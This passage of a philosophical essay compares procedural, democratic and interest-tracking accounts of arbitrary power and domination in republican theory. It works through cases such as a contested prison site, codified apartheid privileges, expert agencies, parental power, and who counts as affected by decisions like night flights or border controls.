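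Pettit responds by supplementing elections with the rule of law, checks and balances, entrenched rights and a duty to justify decisions. These all limit what officials can do and make it harder for them to resist the public. The people must also be able to amend this framework, though not in a way that lets one group shut another out. He suggests that some changes might need a supermajority in a referendum. This partly answers the question of who makes the rules, which gave Lovett so much trouble. But a supermajority rule also protects bad arrangements, because a minority that benefits from the existing constitution can use the rule to block a reform that most people want.

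### Contesting the site of a prison

Most contemporary republicans reject the populist idea that a law is legitimate only if it expresses the collective will of the people. Many prefer what Pettit calls contestatory democracy, in which citizens can effectively challenge what their representatives and officials decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes three requirements for it from *Republicanism*: publicly debated reasons, impartial forums, and an equal opportunity for everyone to object. Lovett also asks for the first two.

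A ministry might shortlist three towns for a new prison and pick a former mining town, where many residents are against it. The ministry has to publish its reasons, which might be that the land is cheap, the court is twenty minutes away and families can visit by train. Pettit calls these common reasons, considerations that people on all sides accept as relevant. "The other two towns are in marginal constituencies" is not a common reason, and neither is "people there won't make a fuss". Where two options do equally well, Pettit wants the tie-break to rest on common reasons too. The ministry might draw lots, but it could not choose a town because its mayor belongs to the opposition.

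The residents then need real access to the process. If the only hearing takes place on a weekday morning in the capital, three hours away, and an objector needs a planning lawyer to be taken seriously, the richest of the three towns could contest the decision but the mining town probably could not. An evening hearing in the town, free copies of the technical reports and some money for an independent survey would help. Prisoners' families need equal access too, even if the residents don't want to hear from them, and may have strong reasons to prefer this site because of the railway station.

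Residents might show at a hearing that a ministry left the cost of a flood defence out of its figures. If the panel can only write a report that the minister is free to ignore, the ministry has only consulted them. They begin to have some control if the panel can cancel the decision and order a new one, although the ministry will still make the new decision.

The ministry redoes its calculations with flood defence included, and the mining town is still the best site. The panel upholds the decision, so the residents lose. Democratic control never guaranteed that they would win, but defenders of the democratic view have to explain why the residents can lose without coming under somebody else's arbitrary power.

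### The eyeball and tough-luck tests

Pettit applies his eyeball test to relations between citizens, who pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear. He has a parallel tough-luck test for their relations with the state, which they pass if those who dislike a decision can reasonably put it down to bad luck rather than to a will that is hostile or indifferent to them.

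The eyeball test depends on whether people have good reason to fear or defer to others, because feelings can mislead. A very timid person may avoid everyone's gaze though nobody has power over him, and a defiant slave may look her owner in the eye. Pettit does not demand equal wealth. One citizen may travel by private jet and another by bus, provided the money does not make the bus passenger beholden to the richer citizen. The choices that need protection are ones that everyone could make at the same time and still enjoy. Everyone can travel freely under the rules of the road, but they cannot all drive on whichever side they like. Nor can everyone address a meeting at will, because nobody would be heard.

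Pettit lets the weaker party apply the test by judging whether there is reason to be afraid. This fits the democratic view, but it is hard to reconcile with his remark elsewhere that local standards determine what counts as good reason. In a village where everyone has always deferred to the landowner, a tenant may honestly report that polite tenants have nothing to fear, but an outside observer would want to know what happens to rude ones.

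The residents of the mining town have some reason to accept that they were unlucky. The ministry gave reasons that applied to all three towns, it had to answer the residents' objection, and a body it did not control checked the result. If the ministry had chosen the town because it expected little resistance there, the residents would have had no such reason, even if the prison and the site were the same.

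If the town has also received a landfill, an incinerator and a lorry depot over thirty years, and each decision survived its own appeal, bad luck becomes hard to believe in. A forum that hears one case at a time could miss this pattern, because each decision looks defensible by itself. Pettit allows that the reason for believing in bad luck can be defeated. To take that seriously, the forum would have to let people bring evidence about how earlier decisions had gone, which appeal bodies with narrow terms of reference often exclude.

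### What Bohman, Laborde, Richardson and Forst add

James Bohman extends the democratic view beyond the single state and emphasizes membership. In a chapter of Dahl and Nexø's *To Be Unfree* (2014), Christian Rostbøll uses Bohman's phrase "common liberty held with others" to describe what stateless people lack. A stateless person may have no master but still have no share in controlling any of the governments that decide where she can live.

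Cécile Laborde is concerned with what people have reason to value, which may differ from what they do value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view is attractive because, if only people's actual values count, we cannot recognise the domination of someone whom propaganda has taught to want very little. The danger is that somebody else has to judge what she has reason to want, as Bob thought he was doing when he took the key.

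On Henry Richardson's account, only someone with the power to change other people's rights and duties can dominate them. A neighbour who could slash my tyres does not dominate me, because he cannot place me under an obligation. A legislature can place people under obligations, and it dominates them unless its power comes from fair deliberation among free and equal citizens and respects their basic rights. The account explains well why official power needs a special kind of control, but it also implies that a gangster who collects protection money does not dominate the shopkeepers who pay him, which seems wrong.

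Rainer Forst starts from a *right to justification*, under which nobody may treat people in a way that cannot be adequately justified to them. The people affected decide in actual dialogue whether the reasons are adequate. Those reasons must be reciprocal, so that nobody claims an exemption they would deny to others, and general, so that everyone affected could share them. A minister who refuses to have a prison in his own district, but would not let other districts refuse, violates reciprocity. Forst also gives the worst-off a qualified veto over arrangements that violate their basic standing as equals. He adds a moral reason for people to control the power they live under, which is that they are entitled, as autonomous persons, to make its rules.

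Pettit thinks that he and Forst mostly disagree about words. Forst calls power arbitrary when it lacks adequate justification, and Pettit calls it arbitrary when it is subject to the power-holder's will, but both think that being subject to such a will is what makes the power unjustifiable. He suspects one real difference. Pettit holds that democracy should select certain arrangements because they protect people from domination, and he thinks Forst may hold that the arrangements protect people because democracy selected them. Suppose a fair vote abolishes all legal protection for tenants. Pettit can say that their landlords now dominate them. Someone who holds the second view must find a fault in the vote, or show that the result undermines the tenants' standing to take part in future votes, before saying the same.

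### Does the view assume what it should explain?

As Lovett's side points out, a *fair* share of control is a moral idea. This could make the democratic view circular. If we must know how justice would divide power before we can say who is dominated, we cannot use domination to explain why an unfair division of power is unjust. John Christman, Victoria Costa and Christopher McMahon have criticised Pettit on related grounds.

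One reply is that we can describe a share of control without approving of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone may call a wider franchise "more democratic" and still think it a terrible idea. A researcher could find out whether every adult's vote has the same weight, whether ministers obey the appeal panels, and how often poor objectors win compared with rich ones, and people who disagree about justice could accept the findings.

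Pettit can also say that he derived equality from the idea of domination rather than from a theory of fairness, because anyone with a smaller share of control is exposed to those with a larger one. An aristocrat who thinks the lower orders ought to have less power can agree that this leaves them at the mercy of those above them, without objecting to it.

These replies protect the central claim, that domination depends on who controls a power, but they do less to settle how much control is enough. An equal share might mean an equal vote, an equal chance of ending up on the winning side or an equal power to block, and the facts alone don't settle which of these to require. Pettit's tough-luck test has a similar problem. It asks whether the losers have reason for resentment, and it is difficult to say what people may reasonably resent without some idea of what others owe them. Pettit can answer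 that the test is a benchmark for applying the concept and not part of its definition, but anyone who uses it will still be making moral judgements. Lovett's ignorability test is less exposed to this problem, because a landlord can decide on grounds of prudence whether to ask about the bookkeeper's boss, without a theory of justice.

Forst and Richardson accept the charge, since their accounts of domination are moral from the start. This lets them explain why domination is wrong, but they give up the hope that people with different ideas of justice might agree on who is dominating whom. That is a serious loss for an inspector or a court that has to produce findings both sides will accept.

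### Editors and authors

Other critics complain that Pettit asks for too little democracy. He has compared citizens to editors, who can send back a text they did not write. Robin Celikates, in another chapter of Dahl and Nexø's collection, objects that republicans used to want the people who live under a law to be its authors. Citizens who can only contest decisions enter the process late. They have to prove that the government has neglected their interests, in forums the government set up, on an agenda they did not choose. In the prison dispute, the panel hears arguments about which town should have the prison, but before anyone could object, the ministry had decided that the country needed another one.

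Celikates also suspects that Pettit's theory allows paternalism to return. Under it, a government could count as non-dominating if it correctly worked out what its citizens want and provided forums for complaints, even if hardly anyone took part in making the laws. Pettit once wrote that a self-ruling people might often run "on automatic pilot". Richardson replied that when decisions emerge from unexamined routines, someone other than the people is ruling, and Celikates adds that passive citizens gradually lose the skills and energy they would need in a crisis. Nadia Urbinati, whose article "Unpolitical Democracy" (2010) Celikates cites, similarly worries that handing contentious questions to impartial expert bodies devalues ordinary political argument.

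Part of the answer is that Pettit's model includes more participation than this. Citizens elect the legislators and must share equally in controlling them, so a well-informed paternalist with a complaints office would not meet its requirements. Pettit also counts civil disobedience as contestation within the system, provided that the lawbreakers do not challenge the state's power to convict and punish them. When Forst proposed combining editorial and authorial control in law-making, Pettit replied, "I can only enthuse." Pettit made these statements after setting out his 1997 model, against which Celikates's criticism has more force. Celikates acknowledges some of the concessions Pettit made in 2012.

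Celikates concedes that authorship also has a limit, because someone who voted against a law cannot truthfully call it their own decision. If an assembly makes all the laws by majority vote, the losers can take their objections only to the people who outvoted them. Pettit rejects Rousseau's proposal to install a general will in the operations of the state, and has elsewhere called empowering such a will an exciting but unrealistic ideal. A minority that is consistently outvoted needs editorial power to challenge laws more than it needs another vote.

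But Celikates is right about timing. People have more control when they help decide the options than when they can only appeal against the one chosen, and nothing in the democratic view justifies leaving them out until the end. A ministry that took this view seriously would keep the appeal panel and also involve the three towns and the wider public while it was still deciding whether to build and what criteria to use in choosing a site.

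The remaining dispute is whether taking part has value of its own. Rostbøll borrows a test from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson: would we still prefer to take part if passive means could bring about the same results? Suppose the ministry guessed exactly which criteria the three towns would have agreed on, and built the same prison on the same site. Many of the residents would still rather have taken part in the decision. If they are right to want that, they want something from democracy besides protection against domination.

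## Cases on which the two views disagree

The procedural and democratic views usually agree. On both, a slave-owner has arbitrary power, and an employer has much less of it once a tribunal applies a dismissal law that the staff helped to choose as voters. The views disagree when firm rules constrain power but the people subject to it do not control it, or the reverse. Four cases come close to this. A ruling group lets judges enforce its written privileges. A leader obeys everyone he affects, although no public rule binds him. An expert agency follows a mandate, but nobody votes on its decisions. A parent decides for a child who is too young to control anything.

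The table adds the interest-tracking view, which holds that power is arbitrary unless something forces it to serve the interests of the people subject to it. All the verdicts are matters of degree, and most depend on details these short descriptions leave out.

| Case | Procedural view | Democratic view | Interest-tracking view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codified privileges | Not arbitrary, if the rulers cannot change the code at will | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
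| Obedient leader | Arbitrary, unless a publicly known threat of removal counts as a constraint | Not arbitrary, if the people can make him obey | Arbitrary where people demand what harms them |
| Expert agency | Not arbitrary, as far as the mandate settles what it may do | Not arbitrary, if the people control the mandate and can contest decisions | Not arbitrary, if something forces it to serve the public's interests |
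| Parent and young child | Arbitrary within the wide limits that the law sets | Arbitrary, because the child controls nothing | Not arbitrary, as far as the law makes the parent serve the child's interests |

### Privileges that judges enforce

Lovett devised the case of codified privileges in 2012, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination quotes it. One group in a society has far more power than the others and uses it over them without constraint. The others are too weak to challenge the group, so they ask only that it write down its rights and privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The group agrees, because it loses little by following rules designed to benefit it.

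Suppose a member of the ruling group used to be able to take as much of a farmer's harvest as he liked. The code now entitles him to a third, and a judge makes him return anything more. The farmer can plan what to plant and no longer has to keep him in a good mood. For Lovett, the code reduces domination even though nobody asked the farmer what it should say.

The farmer is clearly better off, but it is less clear how far this kind of improvement could go. In 2010 Lovett suggested that South African apartheid and Jim Crow segregation in the American South might cease to be systems of domination if officials kept strictly to explicit rules. They would still be oppressive. According to *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (Blunt 2015), Lovett answers the obvious objection by saying that a society can be unfair without domination, and that the word would lose its precision if it covered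 every injustice.

The philosophers Samuel Arnold and John Harris, who defend the interest-tracking view, think this reply forces Lovett to accept too much. Republicans usually treat non-domination as the core of justice, so they praise a rule highly when they say it removes domination. On Lovett's definition, a well-publicised and reliably enforced rule to expel minority students would earn that praise. The objection is stronger against his 2010 theory than against his later work, which gives non-domination less weight.

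Lovett's verdict follows from his definition only if the code binds the ruling group as a whole. If the group can raise its share from a third to a half before the next harvest, the farmer still depends on what the rulers want. Lovett's ignorability test gives the same result. Under strict apartheid, a bank considering a loan to a black shopkeeper can ignore the local inspector's temper, but it has to consider what the white electorate might vote for next year. So apartheid with a whites-only parliament is still domination by Lovett's definition, however honest its judges are. The two views disagree about a code that the rulers cannot easily change.

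### Personal and social sources, interactional and systemic sites

Blunt thinks Lovett's verdict is wrong even then. He asks where dominating power comes from (what he calls its *source*) and where it operates (its *site*).

The source of power is personal when it is someone's own strength, weapons or wealth, as with a gunman, and social when it is an institution, as with a slave-owner. Lovett treats the institution of slavery as a support for the owner's power over the slave. He thinks their relationship would be fundamentally the same if slavery were abolished and the owner could still control her former slaves. Blunt replies that the relationship would be new, because the owner would now impose by her own force a status that the law used to impose. Blunt does not require the institution to be official. Custom alone can give men power over women, and people in illegal debt bondage are dominated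 although no law recognises their condition.

Domination is interactional when one person can interfere arbitrarily with another in their dealings. It is systemic when the arbitrary power lies in setting the rules that fix each person's position. A slave-owner has interactional power because he can decide each morning how to treat his slaves. Under a strictly enforced apartheid code, no white individual has this power over a black one. But white people made the code, and black people could neither help write its rules nor challenge them, so Blunt concludes that systemic domination remains.

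Blunt gives the example of a state with an established religion that bars members of other churches from its best universities. The officer who turns down such an applicant has no choice under the rules, so she has no arbitrary power. He calls her an "agent of domination" and reserves "dominating agent" for someone who could decide as she pleased. The applicant has still lost the option of attending, just as he would have if a bigoted officer had rejected him, and he has no way to contest the rule.

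Blunt also imagines a gunman who threatens to kill a passer-by unless he hands over his money. The gunman has an accomplice who will beat the gunman if he shoots anyone who has paid. The passer-by knows the rule and can rely on its enforcement, but it would be strange to say that the accomplice has ended the domination. That seems right, but the example is a weaker objection to Lovett than Blunt thinks. Nothing constrained the gunman when he chose the rule, so Lovett can say that the passer-by was subject to arbitrary power at that moment. The example refutes only a view that considers how rules operate and ignores the power to make them.

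Pettit's view would also have a problem if it ignored how the rules are made. By 2008 he was describing domination as "alien control", meaning interference that a person cannot counter or redirect. Under strict apartheid, a black worker whose employer breaks the code can counter him by going to court. Blunt points out that if we look only at such dealings between individuals, Pettit has to agree with Lovett that the worker is not dominated. Blunt therefore extends Pettit's demand for control to the making of the rules.

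Pettit now distinguishes two kinds of state power. A state has *discriminatory* power if it can deal with individuals as it likes, without treating like cases alike. It has *discretionary* power if it can choose as it likes which laws to impose on everyone. He argues that the rule of law, backed by an independent judiciary, curbs only discriminatory power. To curb discretionary power, citizens must be able to choose officials and contest what they do. The codified privileges do not even apply uniformly to everyone, and they leave the rulers as free as before to choose the laws. On the democratic view, then, the verdict against them follows from the definition, without any special intuition about apartheid.

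Identifying who dominates is harder when nobody can change the rules. Blunt imagines a legislator who lays down the laws of apartheid and then dies, leaving automatons that nobody can reprogram to enforce them impartially. The privileged group has no more control over its position than the group beneath it, and the machines have no will of their own. Blunt tentatively suggests that this might be "pure" systemic domination, although he thinks the possibility is too remote to be pressing. Lovett had earlier imagined an island whose slave-owners all repent one night and leave for good, but whose slavery law is never repealed. He thinks the remaining inhabitants are no longer dominated, because nobody is left to interfere with them.

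The island is an easier case for Lovett than Blunt's automatons, because the automatons enforce the law and no one on the island does. But Pettit, like Lovett, holds that only an agent can dominate, and Blunt's story contains no living agent with power over the laws. So the people under the automatons do not count as dominated under Pettit's full definition, even though they plainly do not control the automatons. Anyone who still wants to call this domination has to rely on intuition or, like Blunt, drop the requirement of an agent.

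### Deliberative isolation

McCammon (2015), in *Re[Public]an Reasons*, offers a way to condemn the codified privileges without saying that a system can dominate. On his definition, power must first be "impositional", meaning that its holder can make refusing to cooperate worse for people than cooperating, across a wide range of demands. Such power is domination to the extent that the holder uses it in *deliberative isolation*, guided only by his or her own sense of what is best.

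A rule against whipping makes a tormentor less isolated in this sense, even if his victim had no say in the rule. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, McCammon adds that a group can make laws in isolation if its members have a say and the people beneath them do not. A code may therefore reduce each ruler's isolated power without reducing that of the ruling group.

A public code may even strengthen the dominant group. Suppose a new code reserves the post of mine foreman for white men, and a white mine owner wants to promote a black miner to it. Before the code, the miner's prospects depended on the owner's whim, which happened to be favourable. Now the owner cannot promote him without breaking the law, so the code also protects the group's supremacy against its own more generous members.

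McCammon's account seems to describe the codified privileges better than Lovett's definition or Blunt's. Under that account, the farmer's position has improved, and the ruling group is the dominator. But the account does not clearly support Pettit's demand for control. Rulers who had to give the farmers a hearing and answer their objections would be less isolated, even if the farmers could not overrule them. McCammon requires the state to remain accountable to the people under it, and people can hold someone to account without controlling what he does.

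### What the interest-tracking view adds

Arnold and Harris reject both main views. They argue against Lovett that constraints can be firm and still terrible, as in the example of the expelled students. They argue against Pettit that giving citizens a vote is only a fair procedure, which can still produce dominating laws. A town might hold a strictly equal vote and decide to cut the water supply to its one Roma street. Pettit would ask whether the people on that street really had an equal share of control. Arnold and Harris think we can tell that the law is dominating without answering that question, because we already know what it does to the people there.

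Arnold and Harris call their view "interest substantivism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires power to serve whatever benefits everyone in their role as citizens. Arnold and Harris compare a country where people have a say in the laws with a Sweden where people would have to trust the politicians. They answer that if Sweden's laws effectively protect people's interests, those laws will forbid officials to interfere arbitrarily, and nobody there needs to rely on the lawmakers' generosity.

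This answer depends on what keeps the laws good. If Swedish lawmakers could repeal the protections next week, a resident without a vote would be in the same position as the slave with the kindly owner. If something reliably prevents repeal, she is much safer, and it is an open question whether she also needs a vote. The interest-tracking view is plausible only if we read the word "forced" in its definition literally.

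Lovett's main objection to a view based on interests is that it turns every question about domination into one about the common good, leaving nothing to ask about domination once we know what is good for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we would still have to ask how to make sure that power serves that good. A kindly slave owner may already provide what is good for his slaves, but nothing makes him do so.

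Lovett's objection succeeds in part. Two inspectors who agree on every fact about the codified privileges may disagree about whether the code serves the farmers' interests, because one values stability and the other equality. They would then disagree about whether the farmers are dominated, although neither is wrong about who can do what to whom. Victoria Costa would avoid a full theory of the common good by asking only whether someone can worsen our choices in ways that common sense regards as wrong. But in a segregated town, common sense may help keep people down.

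Arnold and Harris believe that Pettit held the interest-tracking view first and should have kept it. But he had in mind interests that people are ready to avow. Blunt notes that he later contrasted these with "avowal-worthy" interests, which people ought to claim. *Republicanism* also says that an act is arbitrary because of the controls, or lack of them, under which it comes about. Pettit's early wording allows Arnold and Harris's reading, but the evidence suggests that he changed his vocabulary more than his theory.

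### A leader who obeys without rules

Suppose twelve farming families share a stream, and one man opens and closes the gates that send water to their fields. He does whatever they tell him. No rule, written or customary, governs how he shares out the water or how the families could replace him.

If he obeys because he thinks it right, his power is arbitrary on all three views, since nothing would stop him if he changed his mind. Pettit makes a similar point against the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the central evil is being another person's inferior. Kolodny lists conditions that keep officials from being anyone's superior, such as acting only for impersonal reasons and giving citizens equal influence. Pettit argues that, on Kolodny's account, it would probably be enough for officials to meet these conditions voluntarily. Pettit wants a constitution to impose them. He compares the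 case to Nora's in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where her husband Torvald would still have his legal power over her even if he were entirely well disposed and regretted having it.

Suppose the gatekeeper obeys because the families would remove him the same day if he didn't. On the democratic view, his power is no longer arbitrary. On Lovett's 2010 definition it still is, because no effective rule, procedure or goal constrains him. This conclusion follows directly from the definition's wording, but it looks wrong. Lovett's 2022 standard removes most of the disagreement because it accepts any sort of public constraint, and everyone knows what the families would do.

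The twelve families probably could not have this power without something like a rule. Each family will confront the gatekeeper only if it expects the others to join in. On Pettit's own account, a people acts together only if it has a plan under which each person does their part because they expect the others to do theirs, and all of them are aware of this. Once the families have such an understanding, they have a norm, known to all of them, that everyone turns out if the gatekeeper disobeys. One person can control another without a public rule, as Andrea controlled Bob's use of her cupboard key, but a group is unlikely to do so reliably.

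Pettit suggests that a government may obey its people because it fears revolt. Arnold and Harris raise a further doubt about this: such a government will stop obeying if it comes to think its citizens are too timid to revolt. The gatekeeper might likewise test the families by disobeying them in a small way during a busy harvest week, and learn that nobody comes to object. A rule that set a date for choosing a new gatekeeper would protect the families better, because they would not have to be angry to use it.

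A different problem would arise in a dry summer if every family wanted water on the same morning. He could not obey every affected person, as the original description requires, and whoever decided the order would have discretion over the others. The families would need at least a procedure for deciding what to tell him.

Suppose all twelve families on the same stream tell the gatekeeper to empty the reservoir in May, although this will ruin their crops in August. He warns them, but they insist, and he opens the gates. On the interest-tracking view, his power counts as arbitrary because nothing forced him to serve the families' interests, even though he followed their instructions. Most people would say the families made a bad decision and nobody dominated them. A defender of the view could define their interests as whatever they avow after discussion, but the view would then be very close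 to Pettit's.

### Experts with a mandate

Suppose a medicines agency may approve a drug only if trials show that its benefits outweigh its harms. The agency publishes its reasons, and courts can overturn a decision if the agency ignored the evidence. Nobody votes on individual drugs. Patients cannot legally buy a drug that the agency has refused, even if their doctor recommends it.

The agency can satisfy the democratic view without a vote, because Pettit counts indirect control. He includes public or legislative surveillance over appointments among the ways citizens can choose who serves in government, and he also counts challenges to official decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. If an elected parliament wrote the mandate and can amend it, and patients can challenge refusals, the agency can satisfy both views.

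The two views can disagree if the agency is moved to a colony. The imperial government gives it the same mandate and the same honest courts, and no one in the colony can change either. If the empire has bound itself by a treaty that it cannot easily leave, the agency's power is non-arbitrary on the procedural view and arbitrary on the democratic one. Both verdicts follow from the definitions, but intuition is less help here, because the colonists may resent being ruled from abroad and still be glad that somebody tests their medicines.

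Mandates also vary in how much they settle. Pettit contrasts the lifeguards on a beach with the local council that hires them. The lifeguards have a ready plan for each of a few situations, such as a swimmer with cramp or one swept out to sea. The council has to work out a plan for whatever danger arises. Public rules can fix nearly everything the lifeguards do, but much less of what the council does.

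A medicines agency often resembles the council. A rule that benefits must outweigh harms does not settle whether an extra four months of life is worth a 1 in 200 risk of a fatal reaction. Trials can estimate both figures, but they cannot show how to weigh them. On the procedural view, the agency should at least publish the weights it uses and apply them consistently. The democratic view also supports letting patients help decide the weights, while statisticians keep control of the estimates.

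Yang (2024), in *Taming the Machine*, argues that republicans need a large bureaucracy to protect people from private domination, but have not solved the problem that the bureaucracy may itself dominate. Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" because no one can be held responsible for what it does. Yang makes three complaints about the republican reliance on legislation: it does not effectively constrain or guide how officials use their powers, treating agencies as insulated bodies undermines non-domination, and citizens end up with little meaningful part in public life.

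The complaint about legislation is the most serious, since both Lovett and Pettit rely on laws that can leave officials a great deal to decide. The complaint about insulation needs a qualification, because an agency can be protected from electoral pressure, as Pettit wants for some officials, and still have to hear objections, explain its decisions and reverse a decision when it loses in court. Yang's complaint is strongest where an agency that is independent of politicians no longer has to answer to the patients either.

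Yang's point that citizens have little part to play again raises the question of whether taking part has value of its own. Arnold and Harris cite the political theorist Patchen Markell, who separates domination from *usurpation* and thinks Pettit confuses the two by emphasizing control. If Markell is right, the wish to take part in the agency's decisions does not by itself show that the agency dominates anyone.

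### A parent and a child

A three-year-old cannot control her parents' power over her in any sense that counts under the democratic view. She can influence it, but she cannot direct it or contest a decision before a body that could change it. If power is non-arbitrary only to the extent that its subjects control it, her parents' power is arbitrary however they use it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit holds that in a state of nature, where there are no laws, even loving parents would dominate their children, just as neglectful ones would. In an actual society, parents are restrained by laws against neglect, teachers who notice bruises and social workers who can visit the home. The child controls none of these. Anyone who thinks they reduce domination, as most republicans do, accepts Lovett's claim that a check can work even if the person it protects doesn't control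 it.

Blunt distinguishes a proxy, such as a member of parliament, who holds power that people have delegated and can take back, from an impartial third party, who holds power in its own right and uses it for someone's benefit. The social worker is a third party, because the child did not appoint her and cannot dismiss her. This counts against defending the democratic view by saying that she acts for the child. Pettit avoids the difficulty by restricting his theory of legitimacy to able-minded adults, but this leaves small children out of his account of who should control power.

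The procedural view covers children without special provision, but on that view their position is not very secure. The law may require schooling and forbid beating, but it leaves meals, bedtimes, friends and religion almost entirely to the parents. To remove that discretion, the state would have to regulate family life in detail, which few people want. Lovett can say that parents retain some arbitrary power and that the value of family life justifies it. This is consistent, but it will sound odd to parents who don't think of themselves as dominating their children.

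The interest-tracking view handles this case best. Ian Shapiro would leave decisions to parents unless they deny a child education or health care, and his baseline is what the child will need to live as a normal adult in a contemporary democracy. A court can apply that standard without asking the child to control anything. The philosopher Eva Kittay goes further and holds that unequal power over a dependent is domination only when someone abuses it or harms the dependent's interests, so a loving parent does not dominate even in a state of nature. Many people share that intuition, but it does not follow from any of the three views in the table, since each requires a check on the parent as well as love.

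The interest-tracking view becomes less attractive as the child grows up. Suppose that at thirty she is competent and employed, but her mother still manages her bank account, and a court reviews the accounts every year to check that the money is well spent. If the mother is better with money and the court is strict, the reviews may force the mother to serve her daughter's interests very well. On the democratic view, the mother's power is still arbitrary as long as the daughter cannot end it, which matches the intuition about this case.

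## Who counts as affected, and whether many people can share control

A mother who manages her adult daughter's bank account has power over one person, so the democratic view clearly requires that the daughter have control over how her mother uses it. It is less clear who should have control when a city decides whether its airport may run flights at night, because the decision affects residents, passengers, airline staff and villagers across a nearby national border. The villagers sleep under the flight path but have no vote in the city. Even if everyone agreed on who should have a say, a million people might have to share it, and a share that small may not amount to control.

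### Affected by a decision or subject to it

The *all-affected principle* gives a say in a decision to everyone whose interests it affects. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, traces the idea back at least to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". The principle explains why the villagers have a grievance even though they live in another country.

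The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle reaches much further than its supporters had supposed. If only the people whom a decision actually affects get a say, then who they are depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on who takes part. If the city's residents vote alone, they choose night flights, which wake the villagers, so the villagers should have voted. If the villagers vote too, night flights lose and nothing changes for them, so it seems they had no claim to vote. Goodin concluded that we should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means almost everyone in the world on almost every question. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that no other reading is coherent, but objects that the principle then cannot serve its original purpose of setting a democracy's boundaries.

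David Owen defends the narrower reading in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) and considers how to specify the options that count. Fixing the options seems to avoid the circle. If the council is choosing between flights until midnight and flights until dawn, the villagers' sleep depends on the choice, so they are affected whichever option it picks. But whoever draws up the list of options then also decides who may vote.

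Even on the narrower reading, the principle seems to give votes to people who plainly shouldn't have them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman who receives marriage proposals from four men. Her choice matters greatly to all four, but nobody thinks the five should put it to a vote. Higher stakes don't change this. In a version of the case from a Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post, *Rights Theory* (2016), a rejected man dies miserable and alone, yet it would still be absurd for him to demand compensation from the couple.

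Defenders of the principle can reply that it applies only to questions that should go to a vote. That gives the right answer about the suitors, but we still need a way to tell which questions those are. The theory of domination provides one. The woman does not interfere in the suitors' choices, because marrying her was never an option they had without her agreement. A vote would give four men power over her marriage. The democratic view is about power to interfere in people's choices, and a decision can affect people deeply without anyone having that power over them.

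The *all-subjected principle* follows this distinction more closely. It gives a say to everyone over whom a government exercises its power to coerce. The suitors get no vote, since the woman coerces nobody. The villagers get none either, because the city gives them no orders, even though they hear its planes. A foreign pilot might get one because the city can fine her for landing late, even though the noise doesn't disturb her sleep at home.

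### Foreigners at the border

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues that no democracy may settle its border policy alone. He holds that a democracy must justify its coercive power to everyone over whom it exercises that power, through political processes in which they can take part. He also holds that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, since guards turn people back by force and the state threatens to punish anyone who crosses without permission. He concludes that foreigners are entitled to take part in deciding how the border operates.

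He bases the right to a say on being coerced rather than merely affected, partly because fewer people are coerced, which makes his argument harder to reject. He also agrees with the philosopher Joseph Raz that coercion always subjects one person to another's will, even when it leaves plenty of good options, as a generous master may leave his slave. If his argument works, citizens may not close their borders without giving foreigners a share in the decision, though it doesn't follow that borders must be open. Ontario and Manitoba leave the border between them open and control it jointly through federal institutions.

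Many democrats would answer that self-government needs a definite people, who may then decide whom to admit. Abizadeh replies with what the political theorist Frederick Whelan called the boundary problem. The people cannot vote on who belongs to the people until someone has decided who may vote, and the same question then arises about whoever decides that. A people can therefore change its membership by vote only after something other than a vote has fixed it.

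Critics have attacked both of his premises. David Miller argues in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that keeping people out of a state is prevention rather than coercion, and that prevention need not undermine their autonomy. On this view, border controls may restrict foreigners' freedom without entitling them to a vote. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* holds that a state needs democratic approval only from people whom it coerces involuntarily and indefinitely. That would exclude the pilot but could include a refugee who has lived in the country for ten years.

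Pettit also denies that a state straightforwardly dominates the people it refuses to admit, because it is not imposing its laws on them, though he allows that republicans may have other grounds for requiring some states to admit some people. That denial fits awkwardly with his definition of interference, which includes removing an option. A border guard removes someone's option of walking to a sister's house a mile across the border. The suitors needed the woman's cooperation, whereas the walker only needs the guard to stand aside. Pettit could answer that citizens have a claim to their territory much as the woman has a claim to her own life, but Abizadeh disputes that they do.

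So the all-subjected principle does not justify limiting the vote to the usual voters. Goodin remarks in *Proximity Principle Adieu* that people who resist giving votes to affected foreigners often say only those bound by a law should vote on it, then retreat from this too when they see how many more voters it would bring in. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the people subject to a law as a subset of the people it affects. If so, the two principles differ in how much a law must do to someone before that person gets a vote. For a theory of domination, the narrower principle is the better starting point, but it has a serious gap because it would give the villagers no vote if the city ruined their sleep every night for thirty years without ever giving them an order.

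### Future people and "everyone concerned"

Unlike foreigners, people who do not yet exist could not vote in the city's election even in principle. Suppose the city leases its airport to a private company for ninety-nine years. Both principles seem to count people born sixty years from now, because the lease will affect them and legally bind them. They cannot influence it today, so any protection they have now must come from somebody else, as a young child's does. The city can give them some control later by adding a clause that lets any future council end the lease at a fair price. A constitutional limit of twenty years on all such leases would also help them, and the procedural view can recognise that protection even though they do not control it.

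The procedural view also has to settle who counts, because it requires rules to be common knowledge among everyone *concerned*. Suppose the city bans flights after midnight and tells the airlines but not the villagers. When a plane wakes the villagers at two in the morning, they cannot tell whether it has broken a rule, and they would not know where to complain. If "everyone concerned" means only the parties whom a rule binds, the view leaves out the people the rule is supposed to protect. If it means everyone whom the flights affect, the view relies on the all-affected principle again.

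Counting many people as affected is less of a problem for the public-rules view than for the democratic view. Translating the ban for another ten thousand people makes it no less useful to the first ten thousand, whereas every extra voter reduces everyone else's share of control. Future people are still a difficulty, since nobody can know a rule before being born. The most we can ask is that the rule be on record and enforceable when they are born.

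### Benefit claimants and the whole electorate

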